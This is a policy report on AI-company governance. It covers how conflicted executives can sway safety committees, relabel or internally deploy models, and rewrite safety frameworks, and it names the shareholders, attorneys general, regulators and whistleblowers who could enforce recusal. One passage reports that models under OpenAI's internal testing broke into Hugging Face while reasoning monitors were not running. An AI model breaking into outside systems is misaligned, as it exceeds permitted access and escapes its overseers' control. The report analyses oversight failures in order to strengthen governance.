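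### Pressure and friendly members

An executive can influence a committee without threatening anyone. Slights found "no threats, fits or fights" in the SolarCity deal, but Musk testified that he would of course voice his opinion when he was in the room. Members of a safety committee may already know what the founder wants and may have to work with him afterward.

Pressure shows up as contact outside the recorded sessions, such as a call to a committee member the night before a vote or a message asking the testers when they will finish. A company can copy Oracle's rule and tell everyone who works on the decision, in writing, that the executive is recused. They should log any contact about the decision with him or his deputies, because some of the undisclosed calls at Oracle involved the chief executive rather than the founder.

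Members who are friendly to the executive are harder to detect, because they may have no stake in the particular decision. Brad Buss, one of the Tesla directors who voted on SolarCity, got about 45 percent of his wealth through his relationship with Musk and Musk's companies. In a 2024 ruling on Musk's pay, Kathaleen McCormick, the head of the Court of Chancery, found that most of Tesla's board was not truly independent of him. She pointed to close relationships and to the "life changing" or "dynastic" wealth that directors had earned from their seats or from investing in his companies, according to Bell, Kristy and colleagues in *Open for Business*.

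Denholm had called her earnings from Tesla "life-changing." Two years earlier, Slights had called her "indisputably independent" in the SolarCity deal. The judges were considering different decisions, and her Tesla shares had risen enormously in value since 2016. A company should therefore recheck committee members' independence before each major decision, by asking how much of each member's wealth and career came through the executive and whether the member has ever voted against him.

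### Relabelling the decision

A committee never gets to vote if management decides that a release does not need its approval. The best-known accounts of this involve a joint safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI set up to review major releases of OpenAI's models.

The main facts of the first episode are established. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. Microsoft at first denied using the model. It later confirmed that its search engine, Bing, had mixed in results from an early version during small tests that the board had not reviewed beforehand.

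Keach Hagey reported two other accounts, both about Sam Altman, in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025. In one, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. In the other, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the joint board's review. She checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman that. A misunderstanding could explain either episode, and neither shows that the model was dangerous.

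In all three episodes, a register of approvals that every director could read would have settled the question in minutes. The warning sign is someone claiming, without a supporting document, that a release has been approved or needs no approval.

Sometimes the dispute is about what the framework's text requires. Not For Private Gain notes that some critics think OpenAI broke California's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, but it held that certain safeguards against misaligned behaviour applied only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, which it judged the model could not do. The critics thought the framework required the safeguards anyway. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the wording was ambiguous.

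OpenAI may have interpreted the rule correctly, but it did so while wanting to release the model. A better rule would presume that every new model and every major upgrade needs the committee's approval. Management could ask the committee for an exemption, which the committee could grant or refuse.

### Moving the contested step inside the company

An executive who is recused from release decisions may still approve a model for internal use. After three months, half the engineers may depend on the model, and its release will look like a formality.

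The risk begins before a model is released. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were undergoing OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it acknowledged that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident" (quoted in Not For Private Gain). OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use in only some cases.

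Anthropic also has some discretion over which internal models its Risk Reports cover. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, requires a report to cover any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Other internal models are covered only if Anthropic determines that they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

An auditor can compare when staff outside the testing team first used the model with when the committee first heard of it. The charter could require approval before, for example, more than 50 employees use a model or it can change the company's code without human review. Usage logs make both limits easy to verify.

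### Rewriting the safety framework first

An executive can shape a decision he is recused from by changing the rule that governs it beforehand. The most disputed rule change so far is Anthropic's replacement of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. It also turned its commitment to security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model into a recommendation for the whole industry. According to GovAI, Anthropic also merged two thresholds for automated research into one. The lower one had covered a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and crossing it would have required the company to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold was a model that could compress two years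 of AI progress into one, which was how Anthropic had already interpreted the higher one. Anthropic kept the protections it already had in place.

Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this had not yet happened. It also argued that the old policy had created a bad incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive measures or even a pause. Anthropic was frank about this conflict of interest, which exists in any threshold decision, but it responded by reducing the consequences of a finding and left the same people to make it.

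Critics replied that the pause commitment had been useful because breaking it would have damaged Anthropic's reputation. Some felt misled, having understood the commitment as binding. Others feared that rival companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. GovAI shared several of these worries but viewed the change more favourably after a closer look. It noted that, from the second version on, a footnote in the old policy had already let Anthropic lower its requirements if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections. GovAI preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, and it valued the new Risk Reports. It still thought Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", and suggested requiring board approval before the company deploys models above a certain capability level.

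The timing matters for recusal. Earlier that month, Anthropic had said it was getting harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the lower research threshold. By the end of the month, Anthropic had removed that threshold. Nobody has shown that it did so to avoid a finding, and a policy this long probably took months to draft. But an outsider can't tell from the date alone whether Anthropic made the change in good faith or because it was convenient.

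Companies can deal with this problem without establishing anyone's motives. A new definition could apply only to models whose training starts after the company publishes it. For models already in training, the company would report the result under both the old and new definitions. If a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, readers can then judge the change.

Failing to write a rule can leave executives as much freedom as weakening one. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached it before the update was ready. The company said it would slow its training while it prepared the update. Ten days later, on 28 August 2026, it restarted its largest training run, although the framework still did not say which safeguards a Critical model would need. Not For Private Gain credits the company with recognising the problem, but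 criticises the safeguards as "improvised at the moment of need".

### Promises that make delay expensive

Management can also make a refusal so expensive that the committee is afraid to issue one. Suppose a developer's contracts require it to refund customers $5 million for each day a model is late. If the committee asks for 30 more days of testing, the company will lose $150 million. The executive can truthfully say that the delay is very expensive, even though the contracts he signed are part of the reason.

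A public date has a similar effect. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI's staff had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May. Its sources said the company had sent out invitations to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its staff. Both accounts could be true, because a team can run every planned test in a week and still have no time to follow up on a strange result.

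A conflicted executive's promises to outsiders bind the committee only if it treats them as binding. Musk assured his cousin that Tesla would lend SolarCity money, but Tesla's board declined. It is easier to prevent the problem by including a term in every contract for a future model that releases the developer if the safety committee withholds approval. Nobody should announce a release date before the committee votes, either. An auditor can check for both by looking for contracts and announcements dated before the committee's decision.

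### Replacing the directors

If the other methods fail, an executive can try to change who decides. OpenAI's November 2023 crisis is the best-known example, although the dispute was over the chief executive's job rather than a particular model.

On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They gave employees almost no further explanation. Three days later Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and any staff who followed. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at roughly $86 billion, so they had money at stake as well as loyalty. The agreement that brought Altman back also settled who would sit on the new board.

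People still disagree about why the directors dismissed Altman. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about safety. The review found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Toner, one of the four directors, said in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, so that it could not tell how well they worked. Bret Taylor, the new chair, answered by pointing to the review. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders could not check the review's evidence.

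Before the dismissal, Altman had also wanted Toner off the board because she had co-written a research paper that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's. He said in March 2024 that he should have handled that disagreement with "more grace and care".

Observers should look closely when a director leaves within a few months of opposing management, or when the executive whose conduct is in question helps choose the replacements. Fixed terms for directors help, but they would not have protected OpenAI's board in 2023 from the threat of mass staff resignations. The directors did not explain their decision, which left others to explain it. A committee that refuses a release should therefore give employees its reasons within a day, as fully as security allows.

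Changes of ownership can weaken a committee without removing anyone. At Anthropic, founders and employees acting together can reportedly overrule the trust that elects most of the directors. OpenAI is reportedly planning a stock market listing in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Safety and Security Committee's contractual rights will survive the listing.

### Moving to another state

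A company can also escape rules it dislikes by reincorporating, which means changing the state whose law governs its internal affairs. After McCormick cancelled Musk's $56 billion pay award in January 2024, several prominent companies left Delaware, mainly for Nevada and Texas, as Bell and colleagues recount. Delaware passed SB 21 partly to stop more companies from leaving. The Delaware Supreme Court later overturned McCormick's ruling, but only on the remedy.

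Tesla moved to Texas in June 2024. A year later, Texas began to let listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3 percent of the stock, for shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf. At a company worth $500 billion, a 3 percent stake would be worth $15 billion.

Delaware's courts may not block a company from reincorporating in another state. In *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the lenient business judgment rule to the travel company TripAdvisor's planned move to Nevada, because the shareholders who objected had not shown that the directors and the controlling stockholder were trying to escape an existing or threatened lawsuit. A company that expects a lawsuit therefore does better to move before one is threatened, so observers should look for proposals made shortly before a major safety decision as well as those that follow a dispute.

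When a company reincorporates, a recusal clause in its old charter survives only if the new charter repeats it. The safest course is for the charter to require the consent of the body responsible for the company's mission before any reincorporation. At Anthropic, the founders' special share could probably carry the shareholder vote, but the board would have to propose reincorporation first, and the trust elects most of the board.

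OpenAI's agreement with California addresses a related risk, that the company might leave the state. The Foundation must give the state's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to moving either its own headquarters or the for-profit company's out of California. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that executives had discussed leaving if regulators blocked the company's restructuring, though Altman said in October of that year that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued. The notice gives the attorney general time to object, but a company can change its state of incorporation without moving its headquarters.

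### A checklist for one release

An auditor or journalist can ask any developer these questions about a single model. A bad answer may have an innocent explanation, so it is worth asking for the document it is based on before drawing a conclusion.

Public material is often enough to answer these:

- Did the company change its safety framework in the six months before the decision, and would the model have passed under the old text?
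- Did anyone announce a date or promise the model to customers before the committee voted?
- Do the company's sales claims describe abilities that its risk assessment says the model lacks?
- Has anyone who opposed management left the board or the committee in the past year, and who chose the replacement?
- Has the company proposed to change its share structure or its state of incorporation?

These usually require access to the company's records:

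- Who decided whether this release needed the committee's approval, and did that person have a stake in it?
- How long had staff been using the model before the committee first heard of it?
- What contact did the recused executive and his deputies have with the members, their advisers and the testers?
- Which test results did management have that the committee did not?
- What did the committee ask management to change, and did management change it?

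## Who could enforce the procedure

A journalist can report that a recused executive phoned the committee before a vote, but only someone with legal power can undo the vote. Who has that power depends largely on where the company wrote its recusal rule. A shareholder can enforce a rule in the charter, and a state can enforce one in its agreement with the company, but outsiders may be unable to enforce an internal policy.

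### Shareholders

A shareholder who thinks the directors have harmed the company can bring a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf. Any damages go to the company. The board normally decides whether the company sues, so the shareholder must first show that at least half the directors could not judge the matter impartially.

After a safety failure, the most likely shareholder claim is that the directors failed in their duty of oversight. Lawyers call this a Caremark claim, after a 1996 Delaware case. The shareholder must prove that the directors acted in bad faith, either by never trying to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or by having one and knowingly ignoring its warnings.

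Such claims usually fail, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let one go ahead. Three people had died in 2015 after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. The company made little besides ice cream, yet its board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety and no rule requiring managers to report problems.

If an AI company's board never discussed dangerous models, its directors would be vulnerable to a claim like the one in *Marchand*. A safety committee that meets regularly, even a weak one, largely answers that claim. The shareholder then has to show that directors knew of a specific danger and did nothing. If OpenAI's staff never told the directors about the suspicious activity they found in June 2026, the directors did not knowingly ignore it. A 2023 ruling about McDonald's held that officers also owe a duty of oversight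 within their own areas, so an executive who hid a warning would be easier to hold liable.

Shareholders of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can also sue over a failure to balance its three interests. Under Section 367 of Delaware's corporate law, they must own, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million in shares if that is less. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 2 percent is about $17 billion, whereas any Anthropic shareholder with $2 million in shares can now meet the minimum. A stock market listing would therefore let many more OpenAI shareholders sue, although they would still have to overcome the protection that *Drakes Landing* gave to disinterested, informed directors.

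#### What shareholders can see

Shareholders may ask for company records before they sue. Delaware restricted this right in the same 2025 law that created the safe harbors (Romanek 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21!*). A shareholder with a proper purpose can usually get board minutes, the papers the board received, and the questionnaires in which directors and officers describe their outside ties. Shareholders generally can't get emails and text messages until their lawsuit survives the company's motion to dismiss.

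The questionnaires could show whether an executive had declared a stake in a supplier. But the lawsuits over SolarCity and NetSuite depended on calls and private meetings, which board papers seldom record. A chief executive who approves a model alone may leave no board papers. Sending the decision to a committee therefore gives shareholders records to inspect, as well as a better decision-maker.

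#### Why they seldom have reason to sue

Suppose a listed PBC is worth $500 billion and a risky release would add $10 billion to its value. A shareholder with $2 million of stock would gain $40,000 from the release. She would have to spend far more than that on lawyers to stop it, and if she won she would also forgo the $40,000 gain.

Her interests change only after a disaster. If the shares fall by 20 percent, she loses $400,000, but if a derivative suit then wins $1 billion for the company, her part of that is worth $4,000. Lawyers who expect a fee from the recovery bring most of these suits, and there is nothing for them to recover from a reckless release that made money and happened to do no harm.

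Someone who cares more about safety than money could buy one share and sue to enforce the charter. She would not need to prove bad faith or financial loss, and a court could order the company to hold the vote again without the conflicted executive. This is a strong reason to put the recusal rule in the charter, though she would have to learn of the breach in time.

### The attorneys general and OpenAI

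The attorneys general of California and Delaware do not profit from OpenAI's releases. The Delaware Department of Justice explains that under state law its attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". So the attorney general represents the people whom a bad release would harm, who cannot themselves sue over a public benefit corporation's balancing decisions.

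California's agreement with OpenAI requires senior people from the for-profit company to be available to meet the state's Attorney General every quarter, and more often if needed. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI has to help set the agenda and provide timely information about its operations. The agreement does not require anyone from the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to attend, so the state should ask its chair to attend too.

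The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice of a new headquarters, a change of control or a change to the company's mission, but not of a model release. The state would therefore get no advance notice that a director with a stake in a supplier was about to vote on a model. It may hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review changes that require this notice.

If OpenAI breaks the agreement, the state can take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement sets no fines, so the most likely remedy is an order to comply. The non-profit Foundation is the party to the agreement, so an order might have to reach the for-profit company through the Foundation's power over the company's directors. The state's promise not to oppose the restructuring also depends on OpenAI having withheld no material facts. If the state learned that OpenAI had withheld any, it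 could try to reopen the whole transaction.

Neither office is equipped to judge a release within four weeks. Delaware's review of the restructuring took more than a year and involved outside lawyers and an investment bank. Both offices could more easily check whether OpenAI follows its own procedure, for example by asking each quarter who recused themselves from which decisions.

#### Twenty commitments, five confirmed

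Lawyers at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode, assessed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026. Their review for Not For Private Gain goes through 20 commitments:

| Finding | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation's control of board seats; the SSC's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The SSC's contractual approval right; meetings with the attorneys general |
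| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety; resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent board committees |
| Too early to tell | 2 | A second director who sits only on the Foundation's board; the first annual report on the mission |

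"Presumed compliant" mostly means that the lawyers had seen no sign of a breach. They could confirm only a quarter of the commitments from public evidence, and they had no power to demand other evidence. They finished their work before Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board. His appointment very probably settles the question of a second director.

Their doubt about the mission-only rule rests largely on incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. These incidents are weak evidence, because a board can consider only safety and still make a bad mistake. The "uncertain" rating matters more for recusal, because OpenAI has not disclosed its conflict-of-interest policy and nobody outside the company can tell whether an executive has broken it.

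The groups asked OpenAI to describe in its first annual report any occasions when directors' duties to the two boards had clashed, and what the directors decided. They also asked whether the Foundation has its own lawyer. The attorneys general can raise the same questions at their regular meetings without waiting for OpenAI to volunteer the answers.

### What *Musk v. Altman* decided

Elon Musk sued as a donor in August 2024 to enforce OpenAI's mission. He had given the non-profit about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and he claimed that its leaders had broken a charitable trust by turning it into a business. OpenAI replied that a donor could not bring such a case.

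Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument in a January 2026 order, published on FindLaw as *Musk v. Altman*. California once let only the attorney general enforce a charitable trust. In 1964 the state's supreme court let other people with a "sufficient special interest" sue as well, partly because the attorney general could not watch every charity. Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor who sets up a charitable trust, unlike a member of the general public, has such an interest, even if the money passed through an intermediary.

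Trustees in the minority on their own board brought the 1964 case, so under the same reasoning a Foundation director who thought that conflicted colleagues had approved a dangerous model might also be able to sue.

Musk still lost on 18 May 2026, when a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late and the judge agreed, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

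The January ruling is therefore one trial judge's view of who may sue, and it would help only a few people. Musk also claimed he had donated on condition that OpenAI stay non-profit and open-source. A donor who objected to a particular release would have to show that the gift came with a condition about safety. Private plaintiffs can also have mixed motives. Musk owned a competitor, and OpenAI argued that he had tried to hire away its staff, but the jury never reached that defence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

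The trial did bring out evidence that no regulator had published, including the SSC chair's testimony about delayed models and private notes from 2017 by Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president. In the notes, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He was writing about the company's structure, not about safety, but direct evidence of an executive's financial motives is rare.

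### What regulators require

California, New York and the European Union all regulate how developers manage severe risks. None of them requires a conflicted executive to step aside.

| Law | What it asks of internal decisions | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework that covers internal governance and the review of safeguards before release or extensive internal use | $1 million per violation |
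| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same, with safety incidents reported within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking severe risks; give the staff who assess them resources and independence | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

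California's SB 53 applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, and must prove that the company broke its framework, failed to report an incident or made a false statement about its risks. A $1 million penalty would hardly deter the conflicted chief executive in the hypothetical case, since it is a twentieth of his $20 million launch bonus.

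The law is still useful because it makes a developer's promises binding. If a framework bars the chief executive from taking part in approving a release, his participation violates state law. That violation might also support an oversight claim in Delaware, where judges are much more receptive to such claims when directors have knowingly let the company break the law.

But a drafter who wants California to enforce a recusal rule has to put it in the document the company uses to comply with SB 53. For OpenAI, that is its Frontier Governance Framework, which names no final decision-maker. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it breaks this framework. OpenAI could later delete such a rule, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

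The European code says more about how a company organises itself, and expects signatories to set incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. A large launch bonus for the person who approves the launch is hard to reconcile with that. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but the AI Act binds companies that sell in Europe whether or not they sign. For a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion. The European Commission can also demand documents, test a model and restrict its sale in Europe. It is the only one of these regulators that can keep a model off a large market, but a conflict of interest alone is not sufficient grounds, because the Commission must find a serious risk or a breach of the Act.

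### Auditors under the White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The commitments are voluntary, and Basu (2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies agreed on dates in December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The agreement sets no date for the auditors to finish their work.

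Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that boards would independently review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). This could give directors evidence that had not passed through management. Whether it does depends on who hires the auditor, because a firm that needs the chief executive's goodwill to keep its contract has a reason to soften its criticism. The board committee should choose the firm, set its fee and receive its reports first.

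Auditors may also be better at checking a recusal than at judging a model. Experts disagree about whether a model can automate research, but anyone with the meeting records and call logs can check whether a recused executive joined the discussion. Auditors cannot order the company to act, so the contract should require the audit firm to report a breach to the whole committee within a day. The company could also agree to stop the release until the committee votes again.

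### False statements to investors

Investors can also sue a listed company that misleads them about its safety procedure. If the document for a share offering contains an important false statement, investors who bought those shares and lost money can recover from the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. For later statements, they have to prove that the company knew the truth or recklessly ignored it, and that the falsehood caused their loss.

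The US Securities and Exchange Commission can also act. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay it $200 million over statements about the safety of the 737 MAX after two of the aircraft had crashed. Boeing's former chief executive also agreed to pay $1 million himself, whereas most fines don't fall on executives.

Courts usually dismiss vague statements such as "we are committed to safety". "Our independent committee approves every release" is specific enough to be proved false, so a cautious company lawyer may advise against publishing it. An investor who wants an enforceable procedure should ask for specific statements like this.

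One simple improvement is for a listed company to put its recusal rule in the code of conduct that stock exchanges require. Under exchange rules, the board must approve any exemption from the code for a director or executive officer, and the company must disclose the exemption within four business days. A conflicted chief executive could still take part in a decision with the board's permission, but investors would find out.

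### Employees who report a breach

Most of these enforcers depend on someone inside the company telling them what happened. SB 53 requires large developers to give their safety staff an anonymous channel for reporting dangers and violations. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. This exception is the closest any of these laws comes to recusal, but it is weak because it does not forbid showing the report to the accused.

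SB 53's special protections cover staff whose job is to assess or manage severe risks. Other employees, such as a sales manager who sees the chief executive pressuring a committee member, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Breaking a company's own recusal rule may not be illegal unless the rule is in the framework that SB 53 makes binding, so where the company puts the rule affects who can safely report a breach.

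Internal channels often send reports to the people they should bypass. At Anthropic, reports about breaches of the safety policy at one time went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who approves models jointly with the chief executive. An employee who did not trust the RSO could go to the board instead, where the contact was Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister. A better channel would send reports to the safety committee's own lawyer and prevent executives from seeing who had used it.

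Staff of a listed company can also go to the Securities and Exchange Commission if investors have been misled. The commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. An engineer whose savings are mostly company shares may need such a reward, because a successful report is likely to reduce the value of those shares.

### Whom to rely on at each kind of company

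The ranking below is based on who could act, how soon, and whether they would want to. It excludes employees and auditors, who supply the evidence but cannot issue orders.

| Rank | Non-profit parent, such as OpenAI | PBC with a trust, such as Anthropic | Founder-controlled company, such as Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | The trustees | European Commission |
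| 2 | The non-profit's own directors | European Commission | Securities regulators and investors misled by filings |
| 3 | European Commission | Securities regulators and investors misled by filings | California's attorney general, under SB 53 |
| 4 | Donors and shareholders | Shareholders suing over the charter or balancing | Shareholders suing over oversight |

At OpenAI, the Foundation can act faster than the attorneys general because it can halt a model or remove the for-profit company's directors without going to court. It ranks below them as an enforcer because most of its directors also sit on the for-profit board and would be enforcing the rules against themselves. It would rank first if most of its directors served only the Foundation.

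Anthropic's trustees are the first choice to enforce the procedure because they can replace a majority of the directors and have no shares to protect. But few people can hold the trustees to their own duties. When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it gave itself and long-standing large shareholders the power to enforce the trust's terms, and both may prefer passive trustees. No attorney general has an agreement with Anthropic like the one with OpenAI.

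At a founder-controlled company, the founder can replace any director who tries to enforce a recusal clause, and can usually amend the charter with his own votes. The clause is safest in the framework published under SB 53 and the code of conduct, because outsiders police both documents. He could still have it removed from either, but he would have to do so publicly.
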